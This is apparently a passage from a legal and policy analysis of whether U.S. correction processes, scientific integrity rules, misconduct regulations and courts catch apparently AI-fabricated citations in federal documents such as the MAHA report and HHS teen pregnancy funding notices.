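The leading decision is *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006). The Salt Institute, a trade association, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged statements by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) that eating less salt would lower people's blood pressure. They requested data from a trial that NHLBI had funded and relied on, and sued when it refused. A federal judge in Virginia dismissed the case, and the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal about three years after the original request.

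The appeals court decided the case on standing. To sue in federal court, a person must have suffered an injury to an interest that the law protects. The two groups said the government had deprived them of correct information. The court answered that the IQA "creates no legal rights in any third parties", because it only orders OMB to write guidelines and specifies what they must contain. Since the groups had no legal right to correct information, failing to get it was not a legal injury. The asthma clinic would lose for the same reason, even if it could clearly show that the article did not exist.

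In *Prime Time v. Vilsack* (2010), a cigar company objected to the fees that the Department of Agriculture charged it under a program to compensate tobacco farmers. The company asked the department to correct the data behind the fees and got no answer. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that the IQA did not apply, because setting one company's fee was an adjudication and the OMB Guidelines exclude adjudications from their definition of dissemination. Because it ruled on this narrower ground, the court did not need to decide whether the Act gives anyone enforceable rights.

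In *Harkonen v. Department of Justice* (2015), the Ninth Circuit similarly upheld OMB's exclusion of press releases, in a suit by a former drug company executive who wanted the department to correct its press release about his fraud conviction. Both courts deferred to OMB's reading of the Act. In 2024 the Supreme Court largely ended that kind of deference, so a future court might examine the exclusions more closely. Closer review would not help with the MAHA report, which was neither an adjudication nor a press release. A suit over that report would instead raise the question that the Fourth Circuit answered.

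William Kelly, a former general counsel of Jim Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness who worked with congressional staff on the Act, makes the fullest case for enforcement. His *A Closer and More Current Look at the "Information Quality Act"* (2018) argues that judges have misread the Act by treating it as a free-standing law. The Act tells OMB to issue guidelines "under" two sections of the Paperwork Reduction Act. One of them, headed "Rules and regulations", says that OMB's director "shall promulgate rules, regulations, or procedures". Kelly therefore considers the OMB Guidelines binding rules, whatever OMB calls them. He also rejects the common claim that the IQA has no legislative history, because Congress had discussed the quality of government information for years while working on the Paperwork Reduction Act.

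The Justice Department has opposed this argument in court, in one case calling the Paperwork Reduction Act "a different statute" whose history does not show what Congress intended in 2000. The text can support either side. "Seek and obtain correction" sounds like more than a right to send a letter. But the phrase appears in a list of things that OMB's guidelines must require of agencies, so any right it creates reaches the requester only through OMB and then the agency. The section that Kelly relies on also lets OMB issue mere "procedures", and Congress chose the word "guidelines" for the IQA. Kelly thought in 2018 that a recent appeals court decision might lead courts to enforce the IQA, but by ACUS's account every attempt to enforce it so far has failed.

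A lawsuit under the Administrative Procedure Act remains possible when a regulation relies on a false source, but not over a report like the MAHA assessment, which imposed no legal requirements.

### Too strong or too weak?

Critics on the left have long worried that companies will use the request process to tie up an agency's scientists and delay safety standards. Kelly collects their writings to dispute them, including *Truth and Science Betrayed*, a 2005 paper by Thomas McGarity and colleagues at the Center for Progressive Reform, and a 2004 Washington Post article that called the law the "nemesis of regulation". McGarity and colleagues also opposed court enforcement, arguing that it would slow regulation further.

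Companies and groups sympathetic to them have used the process this way or for similar ends. In March 2004, for example, the National Legal and Policy Center challenged a National Institutes of Health statement about the risks of smokeless tobacco compared with cigarettes, according to HHS's *Year-End Information Quality Report*. But the evidence that requests have held up regulation on a large scale is weak. Agencies received a few hundred requests in two decades, far fewer than early critics predicted, and the Act does not require an agency to stop work while a request is pending. The number of requests could understate the burden, since one challenge to a large risk assessment might occupy several scientists for months. GAO found that nobody was measuring this burden.

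Bakst (2020), a conservative critic writing from the Heritage Foundation, makes the opposite complaint. In *Strengthening the Information Quality Act to Improve Federally Disseminated Public Health Information*, he argues that the Act has fallen short of its potential because agencies have too much discretion and too little accountability. His main worry is that official errors become conventional wisdom. He cites the federal advice to eat less fat, which began with the first dietary guidelines in 1980 and lasted 35 years, in his view despite significant evidence against it. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, *H.R. 6329*, would require agencies to make the correction process available for influential information behind their rules and guidance.

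Both criticisms grew out of disputes over real science, which can continue in good faith for years, and they apply unevenly to fabricated sources. Delay is a minor concern when a request challenges a nonexistent citation, because an agency can settle it in an afternoon by looking for the article. It is a greater concern with unsupported citations. Marcus and colleagues rated 48 of the MAHA report's citations only partially accurate, and a determined opponent could file a plausible request about each one.

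The complaint that the correction process is weak applies to every kind of fabrication. HHS could have left the asthma figures and their invented source online even after a request, an appeal and a lawsuit, because under *Salt Institute* no judge would have ordered it to take them down.

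## Do scientific integrity policies detect or deter fabrication?

A scientific integrity policy sets rules for the people who write a document, whereas a request for correction concerns the document itself. Under most integrity policies, an agency learns of a problem only when someone complains. One provision of HHS's policy would probably have exposed the invented studies in the MAHA report if anyone had followed it. There is no public sign that any federal agency has opened an inquiry into AI-fabricated citations in its own documents.

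### How the policies changed

In December 2010 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) sent agencies a memorandum on scientific integrity. Many agencies wrote their first policies during the Obama administration, according to *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which advocates for these policies. The policies mainly address officials who change or bury scientists' findings for political reasons, and they cover citations less fully.

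The Biden administration asked a group of federal experts to strengthen agencies' scientific integrity policies, and OSTP published a framework in 2023. Thirty agencies and more than 1,000 individuals and organizations gave feedback on it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump’s Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*. Agencies that followed the framework appointed scientific integrity officials, who are career employees and stay on when a new president takes office. HHS adopted its department-wide policy in September 2024.

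The 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, reversed much of this. It required agencies to return to the policies in force on January 19, 2021, the day before Biden took office, until they wrote new ones. Barbati-Dajches found that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and two science agencies in the Commerce Department had gone back to older versions, none of which explains what happens after someone reports a violation. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already rescinded its policy by April 2025, when *Trump's NIH Ditches Its Scientific Integrity Policy* (Borkowski, 2025) criticized the decision.

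Barbati-Dajches also found that NIH, the FDA and the Department of Transportation had removed policies from their usual web addresses. Those agencies may still have policies. For example, HHS's September 2026 report refers to an FDA policy on Gold Standard Science with a section on reporting concerns. The removal at the Department of Transportation matters more here because that department planned to draft regulations with Gemini.

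HHS kept its 2024 policy but revised it. In March 2025 it removed "inclusivity" from its original definition of scientific integrity. The 2026 revisions support publishing raw data and code, registering study plans in advance, using suitable control groups and reporting all results. These are good practices for running studies, but they don't address an analyst pasting a chatbot's reference into a report.

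### Would the nine principles require anyone to check a citation?

OSTP's June 2025 guidance explains what agencies should do under each of the nine Gold Standard principles. The table shows how each principle would apply to an invented source such as Harmon and Ortega (2019).

| Principle | What agencies should do | Would compliance require a citation check? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | Require clear protocols, adequate samples and sound statistics | No. These are rules for designing studies |
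| Transparent | Report methods in detail and release data and tools when feasible | No, though anyone who asked for the invented study's data would discover the problem |
| Communicative of error and uncertainty | Report margins of error, assumptions and the limits of findings | No. "Error" here mostly means error in measurement |
| Collaborative and interdisciplinary | Bring in expertise from other divisions and agencies | No, though an outside specialist might notice an unfamiliar study |
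| Skeptical of its findings and assumptions | Fund replications and have rival teams test each other's ideas | No, though a skeptical official would look up a surprising source |
| Structured for falsifiability of hypotheses | Favor studies that could prove a hypothesis wrong | No |
| Subject to unbiased peer review | Have independent experts assess grant proposals and research manuscripts | No. The guidance does not ask reviewers to check references |
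| Accepting of negative results as positive outcomes | Expect researchers to report findings that do not support their hypothesis | No |
| Without conflicts of interest | Require researchers, reviewers and officials to disclose their interests | No |

OSTP does not mention citations in its guidance, which it wrote for agencies that conduct and fund research. An agency could follow all nine principles in its laboratories and still publish a report with a false bibliography. OSTP also encourages agencies to use AI to make compliance more efficient. Its examples include checking research protocols and detecting bias in peer review, but not looking up references.

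Other parts of the order come closer to addressing fabrication. According to its text in the Federal Register, employees must apply a "weight of scientific evidence" approach when scientific information informs agency decisions. This means considering the quality and relevance of each piece of evidence, including the study's design and whether it was peer reviewed. An employee can't do this honestly without opening the study. Employees must also keep what they communicate consistent with the underlying analysis, a requirement that covers unsupported citations. Neither rule specifies how employees should show that they did this work.

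The order's disclosure rule could fail to expose invented sources. Agency heads must release the data behind influential scientific information, but only data "within the agency's possession". An agency has no data from a study that never took place, so it could comply by releasing nothing.

Trump signed the order on May 23, 2025, the day after the White House released the MAHA report. Employees had until June 22 to start following its rules on using and communicating science. The original MAHA report came too early to test those rules, but the commission's September strategy and HHS's disputed funding notices of June 2026 came after the deadline.

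### When is an invented citation research misconduct?

Federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research, or in reporting its results. Falsification means manipulating materials or changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism means using another person's ideas or words without credit.

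For research that the Public Health Service supports, including NIH grants, the detailed rules are in a regulation called Part 93. HHS's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees it and published a revised version in 2024. According to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, by the consulting firm Ankura, a finding of misconduct has three further requirements. The conduct must depart significantly from what the relevant research community accepts, the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and whoever brings the case must show that all this is more likely true than not.

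The analyst who cited Harmon and Ortega believed the article was real, so her case would depend on whether she was reckless. The Office of Research Integrity's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. If she had never heard that chatbots invent sources, she could call her mistake an honest error. That defense would be weaker if training had warned her, or if she had caught the same chatbot inventing a source the week before.

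It doesn't help an author much that a chatbot invented the material. In a 2018 ruling, *ORI v. Kreipke*, the judge accepted that authors can be liable for recklessly allowing fabricated material into their work, as Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard explain in *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*. Since December 2025, NSF's definition of research misconduct for its own grants has covered misconduct that a person commits through AI tools, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*.

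Federal officials have given different answers on whether a reference counts as "data or results." In May 2026, staff from NIH and ORI wrote that presenting nonexistent AI-generated references "overtly as real" could be data fabrication (NIH (2026)). ORI's guidance that August was narrower. According to Ankura, under that guidance an invented citation may fall outside the definition of fabrication unless the references are themselves part of the data, as they can be in a literature review.

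ORI's distinction makes sense for a review that counts or pools published studies, because an invented study would change the result. The distinction would make the MAHA report a stronger case than the air filter report, since the MAHA report was largely a survey of research and the air filter report had one bad footnote. But an investigator would first have to decide that a policy assessment is research, and Part 93 was written for laboratories and clinics.

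In February 2025, Denmark's misconduct board found that fictitious AI-generated references in a research application were fabrication but concluded that the researchers had not committed misconduct, according to the University Post, a Copenhagen newspaper. Morten Rosenmeier, a law professor, told the paper that false data might not amount to misconduct if they appeared in an unimportant section.

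Proof would be difficult too. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) said in its announcement of the guidance that it does not accept AI detector results as sufficient evidence by themselves. The "oaicite" marker in the MAHA report is better evidence than a detector's score, but an investigator would still need to find out who pasted it in and whether that person checked anything, probably by recovering drafts and chat histories.

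A single pasted footnote is therefore very unlikely to count as research misconduct. The case is stronger against someone who knew the risk of fabrication and pasted an entire bibliography into an evidence review without opening any of the sources.

### Policy documents and political appointees

The March 2025 *Scientific Integrity Policy of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* has a broader category of violation than research misconduct, called "loss of scientific integrity". It includes failing to be objective, transparent or ethical when using research results or communicating about science. An invented source in a policy report could fall into this category even if nobody had committed misconduct. The department left it to later procedures to determine whether a complainant would have to prove intent.

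The policy explicitly covers political appointees, along with employees who use scientific information to make decisions. They must make reasonable efforts to keep the scientific record accurate and correct inaccuracies in their own contributions.

HHS also committed to consulting scientists directly, "where legally permissible and appropriate", when it uses their work in policy decisions. This is the provision that could have caught the MAHA report's invented studies. HHS staff could have contacted the supposed authors before publication, as NOTUS did afterwards. But the words "where appropriate" give HHS wide discretion, and consulting every author cited in 522 footnotes would take a lot of work. HHS could reasonably have limited consultation to the studies behind the main claims.

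The policy applies only to HHS, so it would not cover White House staff if they compiled the MAHA bibliography. It only encourages contractors and grantees to follow its principles. The 2025 order applies more widely, to all employees who produce, use or communicate scientific information, whatever their job, and directs agencies to hold contractors to the same rules as far as practicable. But it prohibits only committing misconduct or "knowingly" relying on its results. An official who unknowingly repeats a chatbot's fabrication does not break that rule, although the duty to weigh each piece of evidence might still apply.

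### Who investigates and who decides?

Anyone who knows of a possible violation can report it to HHS, even anonymously and without having witnessed it. HHS's instructions require a statement of facts and the name of the office or person involved. A reader who could not find Harmon and Ortega would have enough evidence to file.

Under the March 2025 policy, the complaint then goes through these steps:

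1. The department's scientific integrity official, a senior career employee, makes an initial assessment. CDC, the FDA and other divisions with their own procedures handle complaints about their own work.
2. If the official opens an investigation, a committee interviews witnesses and reviews documents. It consists of the official and at least two members of a council of senior career staff.
3. The official decides whether there was a loss of scientific integrity and recommends corrections, which can include a retraction or a requirement to validate sources.
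4. The complainant and the accused can both appeal.

The HHS secretary is responsible for ensuring that corrective or administrative action follows. A complaint about the MAHA report could therefore have led to recommendations to Kennedy, who chaired the commission that produced it. Under the policy, the secretary is supposed to respect the official's independence, and if the two disagreed, either could seek help from an interagency subcommittee.

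The order changes who handles alleged violations. Each agency head must designate a senior appointee, either a presidential appointee or a noncareer executive, to run the process for evaluating them. The appointee may, but need not, consult scientific experts when setting up the process, which must provide for correcting scientific information in line with the IQA. The appointee can refer someone for discipline if the conduct also violated agency policy. Unless another law requires otherwise, this process is the "sole and exclusive" way to deal with violations of the order or of agency policies on using scientific information.

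It is unclear how the order's process fits with the role of HHS's career staff, because in April 2026 HHS still described its scientific integrity official and council as handling complaints. If that process is exclusive, an appointee could presumably overrule them. Agency heads can also ask the OMB director to waive any of the order's requirements for good cause, and the order gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

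When misconduct is alleged in funded research, the researcher's institution investigates, and ORI reviews the result and can make its own finding. Penalties can include supervision of future research or debarment, which cuts a person off from federal funding across the government. The FDA also applies Part 93 to its own employees, according to its staff manual (FDA, 2026). An FDA scientist who invented data could therefore face a misconduct proceeding, but Part 93 would not obviously cover an official who drafted a policy report.

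### The dispute over the order

The government justifies the order by arguing that public confidence in scientists has fallen, that many researchers think their fields face a reproducibility crisis, and that agencies have made things worse by using science misleadingly. Its examples include CDC's guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic, which included edits by a teachers' union, and a federal fisheries opinion that relied on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale, even though the agency thought the projection was very likely wrong. An appeals court overturned the fisheries opinion, so the complaint has support from outside the administration.

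The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents the order as a way to rebuild that trust. Few scientists would object to its principles, which the Miami Herald described as a list that any scientist would endorse. Supporters can also argue that appointees should enforce the rules because they answer to an elected president, whereas voters cannot remove a career official who protects colleagues.

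Critics object mainly to how officials have used the order. By the end of April 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists had counted 574 "attacks on science," 247 of them since Trump signed the order. The group defines these as political interference with scientific work and does the counting itself, so the total is better evidence of the scale of its concern than of any one agency's conduct.

Gehrke and Pacenza describe how the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration cited the order when it shut down climate.gov, its main climate website for the public, in June 2025, but did not explain which principle the site had violated. They also object to the EPA's use of the phrase when it proposed weaker limits on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. The EPA called the older evidence outdated, and the critics say the few newer studies that found the gas less harmful had industry funding. Industry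 funding does not make a study wrong, but an agency that claims to follow the "without conflicts of interest" principle should explain why it trusts those studies over others. Critics made similar complaints about the EPA's formaldehyde calculation.

Both sides are mostly arguing about real research. Neither the government nor its critics would defend a nonexistent study, and an appointee could use the order to remove a citation to one quickly. Control by appointees becomes a problem when the false source is in a document the administration wants to keep, because the appointee would then have to decide whether to embarrass the people who appointed them. A career official has more protection but is not fully independent either, since the one at HHS reports to a deputy assistant secretary.

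### How many cases do these offices handle?

HHS promised an annual public report on the number and outcomes of scientific integrity investigations and appeals, but none appears to have been published as of early December 2026. HHS's Gold Standard Science report lists metrics that the FDA tracks, such as the number of formal adjudications and misconduct investigations, but doesn't include the numbers themselves. So people outside HHS can't tell how many complaints, if any, it has received about its own documents.

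The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) publishes figures, but they cover funded research. It received 446 allegations in 2025 and opened 147 cases, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). ORI reported receiving 713 allegations the year before.

| How ORI closed cases in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| ORI found research misconduct | 2 |
| ORI agreed with the institution that there was no misconduct | 43 |
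| The institution found misconduct, but ORI declined to make its own finding | 82 |
| The case ended before a full investigation | 50 |

Two findings is low even for ORI, which made three in 2021 and seven in 2016, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*. The figure may understate how often researchers are punished, because universities could have acted in the 82 cases that ORI declined to pursue. ORI's annual report does not show how many allegations involved AI or false references.

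### Did anything deter a second failure?

On May 29, 2025, NOTUS exposed the MAHA report's invented studies and the Federal Register published the presidential order on the use of science. About a year later, HHS issued the funding notices whose citations ended up in court. By then, the department had a scientific integrity policy, was subject to the order and had seen the MAHA report's invented studies made public.

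Two incidents are too few to establish how often fabrication occurs. HHS publishes many documents, and the rules may have persuaded some employees to check references they would otherwise have pasted in. But the rules did not prevent a second incident in the same department. They might have little effect because outsiders found the false references, officials described them as formatting errors, and there is no public sign that anyone was disciplined.

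HHS's September 2026 report on Gold Standard Science does not mention false citations, the MAHA report's errors or the funding notices, though it would have been a natural place to explain what the department had learned. HHS presents the report as selected highlights, so the omission does not prove that it did nothing. Some of the work listed could help, including CDC's AI review tools, a mandatory course on using AI tools securely and updated scientific integrity training, but HHS does not say that any of these deal with invented references. It also reports that staffing problems have made it hard for several divisions to sustain high-quality scientific work.

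HHS is more explicit with the researchers it funds. NIH warned applicants in 2025 that using AI could lead to "fabricated citations" and other misconduct. If it detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to ORI and take enforcement action at the same time (NIH (2025)). In 2026 it reminded researchers to confirm that their information is accurate. HHS employees have less to deter them from citing an invented study in a notice inviting grant applications. They have no comparable public warning and no published case of a colleague getting into trouble for it.

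## Do courts catch what the agencies miss?

Courts can expose fabricated evidence, but only if someone brings a case and checks the footnotes. In *Hennepin County v. HHS*, lawyers for two counties and two nonprofits did both. On August 19, 2026, a federal judge in Washington blocked the HHS policy they challenged and remarked on the apparently false citations behind it. He had several other reasons to rule against HHS and would probably have done so even if every citation had been accurate.

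### What a court asks

Judges review most agency decisions under the APA, which tells them to set aside any that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in the Hennepin County case sets out the usual test, which comes from a 1983 Supreme Court decision about car safety rules. An agency fails the test if it does any of the following:

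- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignores an important aspect of the problem;
- gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence it had;
- reaches a result so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. An agency can choose a policy that a judge thinks unwise, as long as the choice is reasonable and the agency reasonably explains it.

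A judge normally works from the administrative record, the documents officials had before them when they made the decision. Suppose the health agency turned its air filter recommendation into a regulation requiring schools to buy filters, and cited Harmon and Ortega for the finding on absences. If a school district sued, the agency would have to produce the record, which could not include the article because it does not exist. The district could then argue that the finding had no evidence behind it.

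The agency could not fix this by finding a real study after the district sued. Courts consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted and reject later explanations as post hoc rationalizations. The IQA process has no such rule, so an agency that receives a request for correction can replace an invented source with a real one and keep its conclusion, much as the White House did with the MAHA report. If the district won, the agency would usually have to reconsider the regulation before it could rely on the real study.

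The record is less useful for finding out how a false source got into a document. Courts in Washington generally let agencies leave out internal drafts, so the record would seldom include a chatbot session. Under the APA, judges must also consider whether an error did any harm. If ten real studies had found the same effect as Harmon and Ortega, the regulation would probably survive.

A challenger also needs a final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear*, a 1997 Supreme Court decision, an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A draft does not complete the decision, and a report that only makes recommendations usually has no legal consequences.

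### The teen pregnancy notices

Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. Three-quarters of the grant money, called Tier 1, is for repeating programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The other quarter, Tier 2, is for developing and testing new programs. Congress set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence education.

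In July 2025, HHS told grantees that material that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors could fall outside the program. Judge Beryl Howell struck down that notice in October because it was vague and HHS had not explained it. On June 23, 2026, HHS tried again with two notices inviting applications, one for each tier. New grantees would have to include abstinence education and teach "body literacy", by which HHS meant understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later, HHS cancelled nearly all of the existing five-year grants, which had two years left.

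HHS wrote in the notices that girls who receive body literacy education are much more likely to remain abstinent than "their body-illiterate peers". It cited journal articles for this and related statements.

### Seven articles

On July 4, a legal assistant for the plaintiffs' lawyers tried to find every article in the footnotes. She had checked citations in legal briefs and regulatory comments before. Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers, described the search in a sworn declaration filed with Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

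The assistant first pasted each reference into Google and found exact matches for two of the seven. For the other five, she looked through the tables of contents of the cited journal issues. When that failed, she searched the authors' websites, CVs and publication lists.

| Article as HHS cited it | What the plaintiffs' lawyers found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and others, "Understanding Factors Contributing to Unintended Pregnancy", *American Journal of Public Health*, 2012 | Not in the issue or on Hall's CV. HHS gave the pages as 1–8, but the issue's print articles start at page 388 | Apparently nonexistent |
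| Klaus, "Abstinence and Teen Fertility Awareness", Life Issues Institute, 2004 | Not in the institute's online library or among the publications of Hanna Klaus, a doctor who has taken anti-abortion positions | Apparently nonexistent |
| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception", *Contraception*, 2012 | The two authors published an article with a similar title, on perceived infertility among young adults, in another journal | Misattributed |
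| Manhart and others, "Sex Partner Concurrency", *American Journal of Public Health*, 2011 | Manhart published a similar title in another journal, but about adults | Misattributed and unsupported |
| Sinai and others, "Fertility Awareness–Based Methods of Family Planning", *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, 2012 | Sinai published a similar title in another journal. It reviews how well such methods work, not whether girls remain abstinent | Misattributed and unsupported |
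| O'Donnell, "Definition of Health Promotion 2.0", *American Journal of Health Promotion*, 2009 | Found as cited | None found |
| Hebert-Beirne and others, "A Pelvic Health Curriculum in School Settings", *Journal of Pediatric and Adolescent Gynecology*, 2017 | Found as cited | None found |

The Manhart reference is the most misleading of the misattributed ones. The real article's subtitle ends with "Among Urban 18-39-Year-Olds", but the HHS version ends with "Among Adolescents". HHS cited it in a passage on adolescent decisions about sex, so the altered title made a study of adults look relevant. Both apparently nonexistent articles were cited in the Tier 1 notice, which was for programs that already had evidence behind them.

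Hennepin County argued that the errors in the notices made it reasonable to infer that HHS had used AI to draft them. It did not rely on a leftover marker like the "oaicite" tags in the MAHA report. The errors fit the usual pattern of AI fabrication, with real researchers, real journals and titles that are nearly right. But the person who wrote the notices could have copied the references from another document without checking them.

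### What the judge held

HHS had nine days to answer the motion. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), HHS argued mainly that the court could not hear the case. It said that a full discussion of whether the policy was lawful was "not possible in this emergency posture". According to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026), HHS did not defend the citations.

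Judge Christopher Cooper concluded that the new policy was likely arbitrary and capricious. Some of its central terms were too vague. HHS had told grantees to avoid "gender ideology" and content that "normalizes" teen sex, but defined neither term. Several requirements ran counter to the evidence or ignored important questions, such as how to run a pregnancy prevention program without discussing sex. HHS had also departed sharply from its earlier policy without properly acknowledging or explaining the change.

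The citations come up on page 46 of the 61-page opinion, in the discussion of body literacy. Cooper wrote that HHS had cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" in the text, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He quoted Talmor's statement that five of the seven articles could not be found as cited.

The judge did not find that HHS had used AI. He also stopped short of finding that the articles do not exist, which is understandable because he was ruling on an early record that HHS had not rebutted. The APA did not require him to settle either question, because it requires an agency to have evidence and reasons for its decision regardless of who or what drafted the text.

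Cooper had other objections to the body literacy requirement. HHS had acknowledged a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Calleen Simon of SIECUS, a sex education group and one of the plaintiffs, had looked for programs that centered on body literacy and met HHS's other criteria, and found none. The law reserves Tier 1 money for repeating proven programs, which is impossible if no such program exists.

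At the hearing, the government's lawyer tried to soften the policy by saying that not all of a grantee's programming had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought this might be sensible, but it contradicted the notices. He disregarded it because it came from the lawyer, not the agency. He would have had to disregard new studies for the same reason if the lawyer had offered some to replace the missing ones.

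The ruling was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects the plaintiffs until the court decides the case. Cooper warned that his conclusions might change. He barred HHS from implementing the new policy through the notices but did not restore the cancelled grants. Claims over government contracts generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and judges disagree about whether agreements like these count as contracts. SIECUS had no such agreement with HHS, so that dispute did not affect its claim. But it stood to lose mainly membership dues, and Cooper did not consider that loss irreparable harm.

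Some news coverage overstated the result. The full headline of Vohnoutka's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026), in HealthDay, adds that the judge "Finds HHS Used Fake Sources". He said only that the sources appeared to be fake, and the grants HHS had already cancelled stayed cancelled. Techdirt's headline said the court had told HHS to stop using AI to cite fake studies. But the one-page *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) does not mention AI or citations, and it would not stop HHS from publishing another invented reference in a different document.

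### After the injunction

According to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, the plaintiffs asked the court on September 2 to hold the program's funds. HHS responded on September 11, and the plaintiffs replied on September 16. The timing probably reflects the end of the federal fiscal year on September 30, since agencies generally lose one-year funds they have not committed by then.

The dispute had not ended by late October. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* that Hennepin County's lawyers had accused the government of illegally awarding program money, out of public view and with unusual haste, to a contractor with links to Trump. If the allegation is true, the injunction blocked the notices but did not keep the money available for the plaintiffs' programs. As of early December 2026, there is no public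 sign of a final ruling or of an HHS explanation for the footnotes.

### Would accurate footnotes have saved the policy?

Courts probably do not catch what the agencies miss. If HHS had cited seven real and relevant articles, its terms would still have been undefined, it would still have reversed its earlier approach without a proper explanation, and Tier 1 grantees would still have had no proven body literacy program to repeat. Judge Howell's 2025 ruling supports this view. She struck down many of the same conditions because they were vague and unexplained, and Cooper's account of her decision does not mention false citations.

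The plaintiffs did not make the citations their main argument either. They discussed the citations in one paragraph of a 45-page brief, under the heading that the policy ran counter to the evidence.

The false citations may still have helped the plaintiffs. Judges usually defer to an agency's reading of scientific evidence, but that is harder when nobody can find the articles. Cooper's "(remarkably)" suggests that he found the false citations striking. They also left HHS with little to say on body literacy, because defending its claim about abstinence would have drawn attention to the sources.

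It is harder to say whether the false citations alone would have been enough. They would have mattered most in Tier 1, where the law requires proof that a program works. HHS would have had a better defense in Tier 2, because an agency can reasonably fund a test of an idea with little research behind it. It could have argued that the errors were harmless, but it would still have needed to explain why every Tier 2 project had to test the same idea.

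### Who can bring a false footnote to court?

To have standing to sue, the plaintiffs needed to show a legal injury. The counties and Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, the other nonprofit, had lost their grants. HHS argued that this loss gave them no right to challenge the new notices, and that plaintiffs who had not applied under the notices were "bystanders". Cooper disagreed because the notices steered money toward competitors and away from the programs these plaintiffs ran, and the law did not require them to submit hopeless applications before suing.

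The plaintiffs had standing because they lost the money and the chance to compete for it. The false citations gave them an argument but did not give them standing. Under the *Salt Institute* decision, a parent or doctor who read the same notices and believed the footnotes would have had no such injury.

HHS also argued that the notices were not final because it had not yet chosen any grantees. Cooper answered that HHS had finished deciding who was eligible. An organization that ran the wrong kind of program could not get the money, whatever happened later, so the notices had legal consequences.

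Most advisory reports don't meet this condition, even when they are influential. In 1993 the EPA published a report that classified secondhand smoke as a cause of lung cancer in adults. Tobacco companies sued, and in 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina threw out much of the report after criticizing the EPA's procedures and its use of the evidence. The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in 2002 in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA*. It held that the report was not a reviewable agency action, although the companies said it had led others to restrict smoking. Courts would probably treat the air filter report the same way.

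The MAHA report is also hard to challenge in court because it came from a presidential commission through the White House, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the APA. A court could still review the report's sources if an agency later cited them to justify a regulation, but the agency might have replaced the false ones by then.

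Even in a case with standing and a final action, someone has to look up the sources. Cooper relied on Talmor's declaration, and nothing in his opinion indicates that he searched for the articles himself. Judges generally expect the two sides to point out each other's errors. This worked well in the Hennepin County case because the plaintiffs had lost a lot of money, had experienced lawyers and needed to check only seven articles. A small clinic challenging a regulation with 400 references might not check them all, especially if it had a simpler argument that the agency had exceeded its powers.

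Cooper also ruled quickly, issuing the injunction 36 days after the plaintiffs sued, while HHS allows itself 60 days to answer a request for correction. But the plaintiffs had asked for emergency relief and shown that their programs were about to close. An ordinary APA case can take a year or more, and the regulation usually stays in force in the meantime.

### When the public can check first

The notices took effect without public comment because the APA exempts grants from that requirement. HHS had voluntarily followed the comment process for its grant rules since 1971 but ended that policy in March 2025. Individual funding notices did not normally go through the process even before then.

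Applicants therefore had to act on the notices as written by July 23. King County, in Washington State, had been studying a program for young men in the legal and child welfare systems. Under the new terms it could not apply to continue that study, so on July 18 it proposed a new abstinence program for teenagers who were not sexually active.

Most regulations do go through public comment first. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency must reveal the important data and methods behind its proposal in time for people to criticize them. (Bills in Congress would require agencies to disclose more of their sources.) If the air filter regulation went through this process, a filter company's competitor or a school official could search for the Harmon and Ortega article and report in a comment that it does not exist.

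A comment like that would be difficult to ignore because agencies must respond to significant comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused an air pollution rule because the EPA had probably not answered one adequately. The agency that received the comment would have to produce the article, find other support or drop the finding. The comment would also go into the administrative record, so a judge could see that the agency knew about the problem.

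The comment process also has a disadvantage for challengers, because courts often refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised during the comment period. If no commenter checked the footnote, the court might not let the school district challenge it, although the district could argue that the agency should have known its own source was missing.

An agency that replaces an invented source with a real study before issuing the final regulation usually removes the legal problem, which is good if the new study supports the finding. But if the regulation depends heavily on the new study, the agency may have to let the public comment on that too. Otherwise an agency could get around the comment process by proposing a rule with an invented source and then substituting a real one that critics had never seen.

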